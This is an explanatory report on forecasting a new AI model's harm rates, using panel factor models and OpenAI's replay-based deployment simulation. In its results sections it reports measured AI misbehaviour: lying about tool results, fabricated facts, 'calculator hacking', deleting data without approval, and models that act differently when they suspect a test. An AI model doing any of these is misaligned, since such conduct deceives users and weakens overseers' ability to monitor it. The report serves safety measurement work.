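# Estimating a new AI model's harm rate from usage logs with interactive fixed-effects panel models

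## The question, the data and the factor model

Interactive fixed-effects models are statistical models for panel data, which are repeated measurements of the same units over time. Economists use them when unmeasured shocks affect all units at once, but some more than others, as when a financial crisis changes every country's output by a different amount. A fitted model can also estimate missing measurements. Policy researchers use this to estimate, for example, what turnout in a state would have been if the state had never changed its voting rules.

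The developer of an AI model has a similar problem. The developer has logs of how earlier versions behaved and wants to know how often a nearly finished new version will do harm among its real users. How much a factor model can help depends mostly on which cells of the table are empty.

### Harm rates, and why two of them do not compare

The *harm rate* of a version (one released or candidate model) is the number of its responses per 100,000 that a fixed grading procedure labels as a given kind of harm. OpenAI tracks such rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with fixed instructions to grade the last response in each sampled ChatGPT conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm per 100,000 responses, 63.4 of harassment,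 and 322.3 in which the model presented as true something its own reasoning had marked as untrue.

The grading procedure has to stay fixed because the rate depends heavily on it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected ChatGPT histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and scored many of the health conversations twice, once in isolation and once with what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. In the Indian conversations that they scored both ways, the high-risk share went from 29.3% to 44.4%, although not a word of any response had changed. (They count conversations rather than single responses, so their figures are not harm rates in the exact sense used here.)

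Even with one fixed grader, the raw harm rates of two versions are not comparable. The overall harm rate in week t is a weighted sum over groups of users, Σ s_it Y_it, where s_it is group i's share of all responses that week and Y_it is the group's harm rate. The shares and what people ask the model can both change in the week of a release, so the raw difference combines the effects of those changes with any effect of the new model.

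Each group's share of traffic matters because harm rates differ so much between groups. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the assistant distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. It reports a rate of moderate or severe cases of about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development. If relationship and lifestyle conversations grew from 5% to 10% of traffic and software conversations fell by the same amount, the overall rate would rise by at least 350 per 100,000 conversations, even if the model did not change.

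Versions also attract different users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compares 24 chat models and finds that users harass the model in 0.54% to 7.21% of conversations, depending on the model. Most of that variation is already present in the user's first message, before the model has replied. These figures measure the users' conduct, not the models', but a harm rate that depends on what users ask will reflect the differences between users.

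Misbehaviour also varies from week to week within a deployment. Williams and colleagues compared this variation with the change from one deployment to the next for each kind of misbehaviour. The median variation within a deployment was larger, but the reverse was true for the categories that changed most, and OpenAI was adjusting system prompts during the same period. What people use the models for changes too. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of conversations over the period covered by WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

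Model versions often do not overlap in time, so a developer cannot compare them within the same week. Williams and colleagues, for example, sampled GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in successive windows with no shared days. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the high-risk share of health conversations rose at every step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The order held after they adjusted for country and type of question. It also held among people who had used consecutive models, which is some evidence that a change of users does not explain the rise. However, a change of period still could, and they concede that they cannot fully separate the effect of a model from that of the period when it was in use.

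### Panels and potential outcomes

The first step of the remedy is to separate the data by user and week. A *panel* is a table of harm rates with one row per user group and one column per week. The rows are groups rather than individual users because harm is rare. At 10 harmful responses per 100,000, a person who receives 50 responses a week would receive a harmful one about every four years on average. A *user group* pools users who share a fixed trait, such as their country or their main use of the product before the release.

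Each cell of the panel has more than one possible value. Y_it(old) is the harm rate that group i would have in week t under the old version, which produced the logs, and Y_it(new) is the rate it would have under the new version. Statisticians call both *potential outcomes*. If a group uses a single version that week, the logs show at most one of the two, and the other is a *counterfactual* that has to be estimated. Xu (2021), in *Causal Inference with Panel Data*, treats causal inference as a missing-data problem, in which old-version outcomes are missing wherever a unit has switched to the new version and the task is to estimate them.

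This framework also separates two questions that are easily confused. How often the new version will do harm depends on Y_it(new), while whether it is safer than the old one depends on the difference Y_it(new) − Y_it(old). Panel methods were developed mainly to answer the second question, and most of their technique is for estimating Y_it(old).

### The factor model

For the old version's outcomes, the model is

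Y_it = a_i + λ_i′f_t + e_it.

The intercept a_i is the part of group i's harm rate that stays the same every week. The *factors* f_t are unobserved shocks or trends that vary over time and are common to all groups. In harm logs, plausible factors include the spread of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) or a news event that leads people to ask the model risky questions. The *loadings* λ_i measure how strongly group i responds to each factor, and in the standard model they are constant over time. With r factors, λ_i and f_t are each lists of r numbers, and λ_i′f_t is the sum of their pairwise products: λ_i1 f_1t + … + λ_ir f_rt. This sum is the *interactive fixed effect*. The remaining term, e_it, is noise particular to one group in one week. Much of it is counting error. For example, a group with 100,000 responses in a week and a true rate of 10 per 100,000 will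 typically have a count that differs from 10 by about three.

The standard reference is *Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (Bai, 2009), whose full model also includes a term for measured characteristics of the units. One of its examples is a model of wages. The loadings are a worker's unmeasured skills, such as motivation and perseverance, and the factors are the changing prices that the labour market puts on those skills. The loadings and factors jointly affect wages, but neither is observed.

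A panel with this structure has *low rank*, meaning that a few factors account for nearly all its systematic variation. Fifty groups over 52 weeks make 2,600 cells, but a model with an intercept and a loading for each group and one factor value for each week has only about 150 free parameters. Because there are many more cells than parameters, the model can estimate a missing cell from the observed ones. Tables of AI results can also have low rank. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) takes a table of language models by benchmark scores, hides some of the entries and predicts them best with rank two. One factor orders the models by general capability, and the other separates the benchmarks by subject. That table has no users or weeks, so it isn't evidence that harm logs are low-rank, and a developer would have to check that on its own panel.

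Applied researchers more often use a simpler model with additive effects, Y_it = α_i + ξ_t + e_it, in which each group has its own level and each period shifts every group by the same amount. Bai shows that this is a restricted version of the interactive model with two factors. With factors f_t = (1, ξ_t) and loadings λ_i = (α_i, 1), the product is α_i + ξ_t. The 1 in the loadings forces every group to respond to the time shock with the same strength. If the groups respond with different strengths, subtracting each group's average leaves λ_i(f_t − f̄), where f̄ is the factor's average over time. A weekly adjustment shared by all groups cannot remove this term, because it differs from group to group. Bai notes that when the effects are additive, the interactive estimator still converges to the right answer but is less precise than one that imposes additivity.

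The factors and loadings have no unique values. Doubling every loading and halving the factor leaves each product unchanged. Adding 1 to the factor in every week and subtracting λ_i from each intercept also changes nothing observable. Bai therefore adopts a convention that fixes the scale of the factors and requires the loadings on different factors to be orthogonal. A group's loading of 2 can be interpreted only relative to this convention and the other groups' loadings. The imputed harm rates do not depend on the convention.

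### A three-group example

The example used below is an invented panel of three user groups over five weeks, with no noise. All rates are per 100,000 responses. The single factor takes the values 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3 over the five weeks. In week 5, groups A and B receive a new version that doubles every group's intercept and removes the factor's effect. Group C stays on the old version.

| Group | Intercept | Loading | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5, old version | Week 5, new version |
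|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 16 (unseen) | 20 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50 (unseen) | 40 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 15 | 21 | 27 | 21 | 33 | 30 (unseen) |
| *Factor* | | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The developer sees the readings for weeks 1 to 4 and three numbers for week 5: 20, 40 and 33. Harm rates would have risen in week 5 even under the old version, to 16 in group A and 50 in group B. The new version therefore added 4 harmful responses per 100,000 in group A and removed 10 in group B. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that it increased harm in both groups, because A went from 12 to 20 and B from 30 to 40.

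An additive model does little better. Group C rose from an average of 21 over the first four weeks to 33, and an additive model applies the same rise of 12 to every group. That puts A's old-version rate at 24 and B's at 42. The new version then appears to have lowered A's rate by 4, when it actually raised it by 4, and to have lowered B's by only 2. The average across the two groups, a fall of 3, is still correct, but only because C's loading of 6 is midway between A's 2 and B's 10. With a donor group (a group whose observed outcomes are used to estimate another group's counterfactual) that had a different loading, the average would be wrong too. An interactive model can avoid these errors by estimating from weeks 1 to 4 how strongly each group responds, provided that the loadings stay constant. If users change how they respond, a problem called *loading drift*, the estimates from the early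 weeks no longer apply.

Three groups and five weeks are enough here only because the example has no noise. Xu says the method's limitations include its need for many units and periods and its reliance on a correct statistical model.

### Four states of the data

What a developer can learn depends on how far the release has gone. At first, the new version has never run. Later, the developer may have replayed old conversations through it, given it to some users, or switched everyone to it.

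**The new version has never run.** Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of such data would leave only one possible value for it. If a version has not yet produced a response, the logs do not identify its harm rate, whichever panel method is used. In the example, the logs of weeks 1 to 4 fit a new version whose outcomes in week 5 will be 20, 40 and 30, but they fit equally well a version that behaves exactly like the old one or a version that never does harm, because Y_it(new) appears in none of the logged cells. The standard procedure, as Xu sets it out, does not predict the new version's outcome either. The analyst fits the model to the untreated (old-version) cells, predicts the untreated outcome for the treated cells, and subtracts that prediction from the treated units' observed outcome. The new version's outcome is used only in the subtraction, so it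 must already have been observed.

Assuming low rank does not determine the new version's rates before any group has tried it. Suppose those rates depend on the same group traits as the old version's, so that group i's rate in a given week is c·a_i + g·λ_i, for some numbers c and g common to all groups. Adding this column to the panel leaves its rank at two whatever c and g are. With c = 2 and g = 0, the three groups' rates are 20, 40 and 30; with c = 1 and g = 3, they are 16, 50 and 33. The assumption does reduce the unknowns from one per group to two in total, which helps a great deal once a few groups have tried the new version.

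A developer can still fill the gap with an assumption, most simply that the new version will behave like the last. Figures from Williams and colleagues show that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, this assumption would have been much more accurate for some behaviors than for others. Harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000, while misstatements about tool use rose from 65.0 to 206.8.

**The developer has replayed it.** In replay, the developer keeps the start of a logged conversation and lets the new version write the next response. This produces outcomes under the new version, but for conversations that people had with the old one. In the example, a perfect replay of weeks 1 to 4 would return 20, 40 and 30 every time. The developer still doesn't know the new version's rate in the weeks after release, or how users will behave once its answers shape what they write next. Williams and colleagues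 found that their replay forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the later rates. They name new applications, world events, added tools and seasonal habits as reasons the logged conversations may stop resembling future ones.

**The new version is in staged release.** Some users have it while others stay on the old one, as in week 5 of the example. The developer can measure the new version's harm rate directly in A and B, but still has to estimate two kinds of counterfactual, the old version's rate in A and B and the new version's rate in C. C is now a concurrent donor for the old-version rates, since its reading of 33 includes the week-5 shock. If the developer chose at random, from a large pool, who got the new version, comparing averages is enough to answer the question for the pool as a whole, and a factor model is useful mainly for groups too small to compare on their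 own. If the early users were volunteers or paying customers, the comparison has to rely on the factor model. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) states that imputing missing untreated outcomes from observed untreated ones is valid only under the assumptions of the chosen estimator.

**Every group has switched.** The developer now knows how often the new version does harm this week in every group, but it is harder to tell whether the new version is safer than the old one. Suppose C also switches in week 5, and the new version's harm rates in A, B and C are 20, 40 and 30. The old version's rates would have been 10 + 2f, 20 + 10f and 15 + 6f, where f is the week-5 value of the factor, but no group is still using the old version, so the developer can't work out f from its rates. If f was 3, the old version's rates would have been 16, 50 and 33, and the new version is worse in A but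 better in B and C. If f was 1, they would have been 12, 30 and 21, and the new version is worse in all three groups. The developer could infer f from the new version's rates only if they depended on the factor in a way it already knew, and in this example they don't depend on it at all. The developer therefore has to forecast f from its past values.

A randomised study at Google Labs contains both of these last states. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, tested an extra planning step in a tool that designs screens for apps and websites. They randomly assigned users to 1,000 buckets and, after a short initial phase, ran 100 buckets with the step and 100 without it. Partway through the 54 days, the platform replaced the underlying models for both arms. Server errors in the arm without the planning step fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. Zhang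 and colleagues do not attribute that fall to the upgrade, because traffic and season had also changed and no users had stayed on the old models. They could estimate the effect of the planning step by comparing the two arms over the same days. After the upgrade, the step raised the error rate by a relative 15.6% (95% interval 5.4% to 25.9%). The study measured server errors rather than harm, but the two comparisons would differ in the same way for a harm rate.

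### Earlier work on language-model logs

Four differently worded searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that fits a factor model to a panel of language-model logs, for harm or any other outcome. The searches did not cover the wider web, and developers may have done such work without publishing it. For now, any claim about how these estimators would perform on harm logs is extrapolated from results in other fields.

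Several studies cover part of this problem. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) has human ratings of harm for eight model releases, but every release answered the same set of adversarial prompts, so the data don't vary by user or week. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) fits the additive model to a panel of online communities by month, but its outcome is the number of posts. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) goes beyond the additive model by comparing a country that got an AI feature with a weighted mix of countries that didn't. Its outcomes are features of the petitions and how they fared.

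The closest match is *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* by Tribbia (2026), a Google researcher. When everyone switches to a new version at once, the usual comparison has no control group, so Tribbia compares users of the same version who gain different amounts from it. For example, a release may improve coding more than creative writing, so people who mostly code gain more than people who mostly write. Tribbia measures each user's mix of tasks in the first seven weeks, holds it fixed, multiplies it by the version's quality score for each task, and tests whether users with more to gain became more active. In simulated data on 100,000 users, 26 weeks and three versions, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect built into the data, and a correction for measurement error brought the estimate to 1.017 against a true value of 1.

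The same design could in principle use harm as its outcome and exposure to riskier tasks in place of exposure to quality, but it would not estimate the new version's harm rate. Tribbia subtracts each version's average from the exposure measure and gives each version its own constant, which absorbs everything its users have in common. If a new version doubled the harm rate in every group, the increase would show up in that constant, mixed with the effects of press coverage, marketing and the season.

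## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, and later compared the forecasts with the rates in real use. Their procedure, which they call *deployment simulation*, does not use a panel or factors. A factor model still has to improve on it, because a developer with logs and a finished model can run a replay before any user has the new version.

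### The five steps

The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old version. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*). The new version then writes the next response to every prefix, in an environment built to resemble the live product. An automated auditor searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list. The developer adds any new kinds to the list and freezes a grading prompt for each kind. The forecast is the share of replayed responses that the grader flags.

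In the fifth step, after release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new version. It then checks whether an important kind of misbehaviour was missing from the list, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for version X answering prefixes from version Y, so their forecast for GPT-5.4 is the 5.4 → 5.2 rate.

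Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI's policies disallow, such as harassment, extremism and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty or avoidance of work. "Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. In "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Evaluation awareness, which is harmless in itself, covers cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested.

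The grader was GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort. For the dishonesty categories, it also read the chain of thought, the reasoning the graded model writes before it answers. The grader needs the chain of thought for the "fabricated facts" category, which covers statements that the model identifies as untrue in its own reasoning.

The data are roughly 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All are from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes temporary chats, business accounts, employees, API use, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

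### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They set the measurement window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release. After the release, they made the replay environment more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. They analyse the revised forecasts, and report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after registering them. The revision changed the predicted rates but not the categories, measurement window, hypotheses or tests.

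OpenAI compared its forecasts with two baselines. The simpler one assumes that each rate will stay the same as under the previous version. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so the team converted them into estimates of real rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line between the logarithm of the test failure rate and the logarithm of the real rate over the three earlier versions, then used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. This conversion exists for only nine of the disallowed-content categories, and three points are very few for fitting a line. In extremism, where no earlier version had failed any test prompt, the line gave an estimate of 0.1 per 100,000, while the real rate was 4.6.

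### Two ways of scoring a forecast

Most of the reported errors are *factor errors*, the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 20, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have a factor error of 2. To avoid dividing by zero when a category has no cases, Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count and one response to the sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the median factor error is 1.5 across the GPT-5 series and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

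The formal tests use a different score, the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the grader flags K of N responses, a forecast p has the loss

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower the less surprising the count is under the forecast. For rare events, this is very nearly p − θ log p, where θ = K/N is the realised rate. The difference in loss between a forecast p and a rival b is then about (p − b) − θ log(p/b).

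The two scores weigh categories very differently. For lying about tools, the previous rate was off by a factor of 3.2 and the replay forecast by 1.04, and replay's advantage under the formula is 97 per 100,000. For evaluation awareness, the previous rate was off by a factor of 4.7 and replay by 1.2, but replay's advantage is only 4.7 per 100,000 because that behaviour is about a hundred times rarer. A few common categories can therefore determine the results of the formal tests.

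### The results

Some of the forecasts, with all rates per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

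The forecast's clearest success was on lying about tools. The rate tripled between versions, and the replay showed almost exactly that rise before anyone on the team had looked at GPT-5.4's real rate. A model fitted only to the old versions' logs could not have predicted the rise. The forecast's worst failure was on calculator hacking, which it predicted would nearly disappear but which also tripled.

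Replay was best at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories with a Challenging Prompts score, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive versions in 13 cases. Williams and colleagues report that replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Nine of the 13 cases come from their retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the four GPT-5.4 cases, replay was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where it predicted no change because no version failed any of the prompts. The gap is narrower when small changes are included, with replay right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

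OpenAI also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realised rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some of the behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the common ones roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published category rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 when the previous version's rates are used as the forecast. Both have a median factor error of about 1.5.

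The data do not support the main hypothesis that replay would forecast better than the previous rate. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Its higher losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking together outweighed its lower loss on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, replay would have the lower average loss, so the test is sensitive to single categories.

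Williams and colleagues point out that replay had a smaller factor error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. They attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the replay pipeline, which matters most where the true rate barely changed. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the previous rate, because the categories that changed by at least 1.5 times are exactly those where the previous rate was wrong by at least that much. A developer also cannot select these categories before release, because it doesn't yet know which ones will change.

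The comparison with Challenging Prompts came out in replay's favour, with p = 0.047, but the history of that number matters. Williams and colleagues give the results at three stages:

| Forecasts scored | Lower loss than previous rate | p | Lower loss than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
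| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. They also found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. Both corrections favoured the baselines over their own method, so there is little reason to suspect that they adjusted the analysis to get a better result. However, a p-value has its usual meaning only if the analyst fixed the whole calculation before seeing the data, and Williams and colleagues say that the final result should not count as confirmatory.

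The result also rests on very little data, only nine categories. The test calculates how often the average difference would favour replay at least this much if each category's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 512 ways to assign the nine signs, and 24 of them favour replay at least as much as the actual result, which gives 24/512 = 0.047. The test treats the categories as independent, but a single fault in the replay pipeline could affect several at once.

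The last hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at or above 2.9 cases per 100,000 responses. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 responses, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten is about half a percent. The auditor found no new kind. This supports the hypothesis only if the auditor always catches a behaviour that appears ten or more times, and there is little evidence that it does. Williams and colleagues show that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they ran the test in retrospect.

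### Where the errors come from

A replay forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because conversations have changed since the developer collected the prefixes. After release, a developer can separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If r(5.4) is the real rate, then

log [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4)] = log [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] + log [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

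The left side is the full forecast error. The term with r(5.4→5.4) over r(5.4) compares a replay with reality for the same model and the same conversations, so it measures the *environment error*. The remaining term compares two replays that differ only in the source of the prefixes, so it measures the *conversation shift*. These two terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Williams and colleagues expected the shift in conversations to matter more than it did. Environment error accounts for most of the largest forecast errors, including the one for calculator hacking. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause of the environment error was that the sampling pipeline differed from the one serving real users. OpenAI has since changed the sampling pipeline.

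This result supports replay, but it only partly answers the worry about changing users. The test was mild because the prefixes came from the same product and from neighbouring versions two or three months apart, with GPT-5.2's from December and January and GPT-5.4's from March. Even so, a 2.5-fold shift is larger than many of the real changes between versions. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

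Tools are the harder part of the environment to reproduce. A search engine returns different pages a month later, and a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' replies. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

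A developer can also estimate the environment error before release by replaying the old version on its own conversations and comparing the result with the logs. The developer could then correct the new version's forecast by assuming that the replay misstates both versions' rates by the same proportion. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, about a third below the real rate of 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54.4, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4.

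The published rates allow a rough check of this correction in nine categories. The correction brings the forecast closer to the true rate for harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, moves it further away for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing, and makes little or no difference for the other three. The geometric mean of the factor error falls only from about 1.5 to 1.4. In terms of the factor model, the correction assumes that the environment error is a fixed effect of each category, additive on the log scale, so that comparing two versions cancels it. Nine categories and one release are too few to tell whether this assumption holds. The correction could not have fixed the forecast for any behaviour that depends on a tool only the new version uses heavily, because the old version's replay would not show that error.

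### Variation from week to week, and conversations from 2023

Drawing prefixes from a longer window of traffic covers more seasons and kinds of use, but makes the prefixes less similar to the conversations the new version will have. Williams and colleagues used long windows and later concluded that recent traffic might have been better.

Their reason was the comparison described earlier, in which the median variation was larger within a deployment than between neighbouring ones. Variation between neighbouring deployments was larger only above the 75th percentile. They excluded weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations, and also GPT-5.4, because its data covered too little of its deployment. The pattern fits the results of the previous-rate baseline, which works for most categories but fails badly for a few.

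Part of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), and part is counting error. The GPT-5 sample spreads 200,000 conversations over about 14 weeks, so a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would appear less than once a week on average.

A factor model could describe this weekly variation with a few factors if it comes from shocks that all user groups share to different degrees. If it comes from changes to the system prompt, those changes would also look like factors in the fitted model, although they are really small version changes by the developer. A developer knows when it changed the prompt and can include those changes as measured variables, but an outside researcher usually can't. The published rates combine all users, so they don't show whether the weekly movements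 are low-rank across user groups.

WildChat is a much tougher test of old prefixes. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts had an average factor error of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right about which of two versions would have the higher rate of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

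WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's in when they wrote, how they came to the service and probably what they asked. Given these differences, a 40% larger error is a surprisingly small increase. The 40% may understate the effect of the shift, because both error figures include the environment error. The average also obscures large differences between behaviours.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined those differences in a companion study of five models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Raw errors were about 37 times as large for six categories linked to longer tasks and tool use, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, as for the other categories. A few extreme ratios probably explain that figure,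 since the mean error over all the misalignment categories was only 3.6. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations rarely include long tasks that a model could misreport.

Replay handles this kind of user change worst. If people ask for the same things in different proportions, the developer can in principle reweight the old conversations, but reweighting won't help much if people start asking for things that hardly occur in the old logs.

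Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models by how often each one misbehaved in each category, once from WildChat and once from real use. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57. Replaying old conversations therefore captures some of the differences between models, even when the absolute rates are inaccurate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, although the models in the original conversations could not have shown it.

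### Limits that remain with a perfect environment

The replay covers only one response, and everything before it, including the assistant's earlier turns, comes from the old version. If the new version is more willing to go along with a risky line of questions, the user may push further in the next message, and a single-turn replay will miss what follows. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

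Replay also cannot measure very rare harms, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could practically measure in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky prefixes and then correcting for it, but this helps only if the old conversations contain the situations in which the new version fails. A new tool or ability may create situations that they do not contain. The results so far all come from neighbouring versions, so they are not evidence that replay would work after a large jump in what the model can do.

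The graders are another weak point, especially for deception, because they depend on the model's reasoning to reveal what it knows and intends. A later version that reasons less openly could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The same error would affect both the replay forecast and the check after release, so the two could agree closely while both were too low.

### Forecasts for later models

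OpenAI has continued to publish replay forecasts, but a search found no later ones reported alongside the actual rates in ChatGPT. The GPT-5.4 study is still the best evidence on how accurate these forecasts are.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would break the harassment policy, before the product's other safeguards acted on them. It warned of "significant biases", which appeared when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* said the replay pipeline had changed too much for a fair comparison between those forecasts and GPT-5.5's real rates.

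The same card gives a forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, far below the earlier figure of 56. But when OpenAI replayed both models through the new pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the apparent fall must therefore come from the pipeline, the graders or the traffic. A panel that joined the two numbers into one series would wrongly attribute this change in measurement to the new version or to a factor.

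The new pipeline seems more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median environment error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. That zero is hard to interpret without knowing whether the new pipeline reproduces calculator hacking in a model known to do it, since the forecast of 1.7 for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

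OpenAI partly checked one later forecast against real use. In replays of employees' coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real internal use. However, it doesn't give predicted and observed figures that can be compared, and employees are not typical users.

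OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the coding test on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the replay forecast will be too low. OpenAI checked the tasks in which neither model voiced any suspicion and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out an effect from unvoiced suspicion.

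This problem is fairly new. In Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT replays, all three measures of such awareness in GPT-5.2 stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. An environment realistic enough for one version may not be realistic enough for the next.

### What replay adds to a panel

After release, the overall harm rate in week t will be Σ s_it Y_it(new). Replay supplies the new version's outcomes, which the old logs lack, but with the user shares and questions of an earlier week. The conversation shift in the error decomposition is the error from keeping these fixed.

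Williams and colleagues pooled all users and weeks into a single rate per category. A developer could instead label each prefix with its user group and week before replaying it. This would produce a second panel with the same groups and weeks as the logs, but with the new version's harm rates in the cells. The discussion below is reasoning from the factor model, and no reported result supports it.

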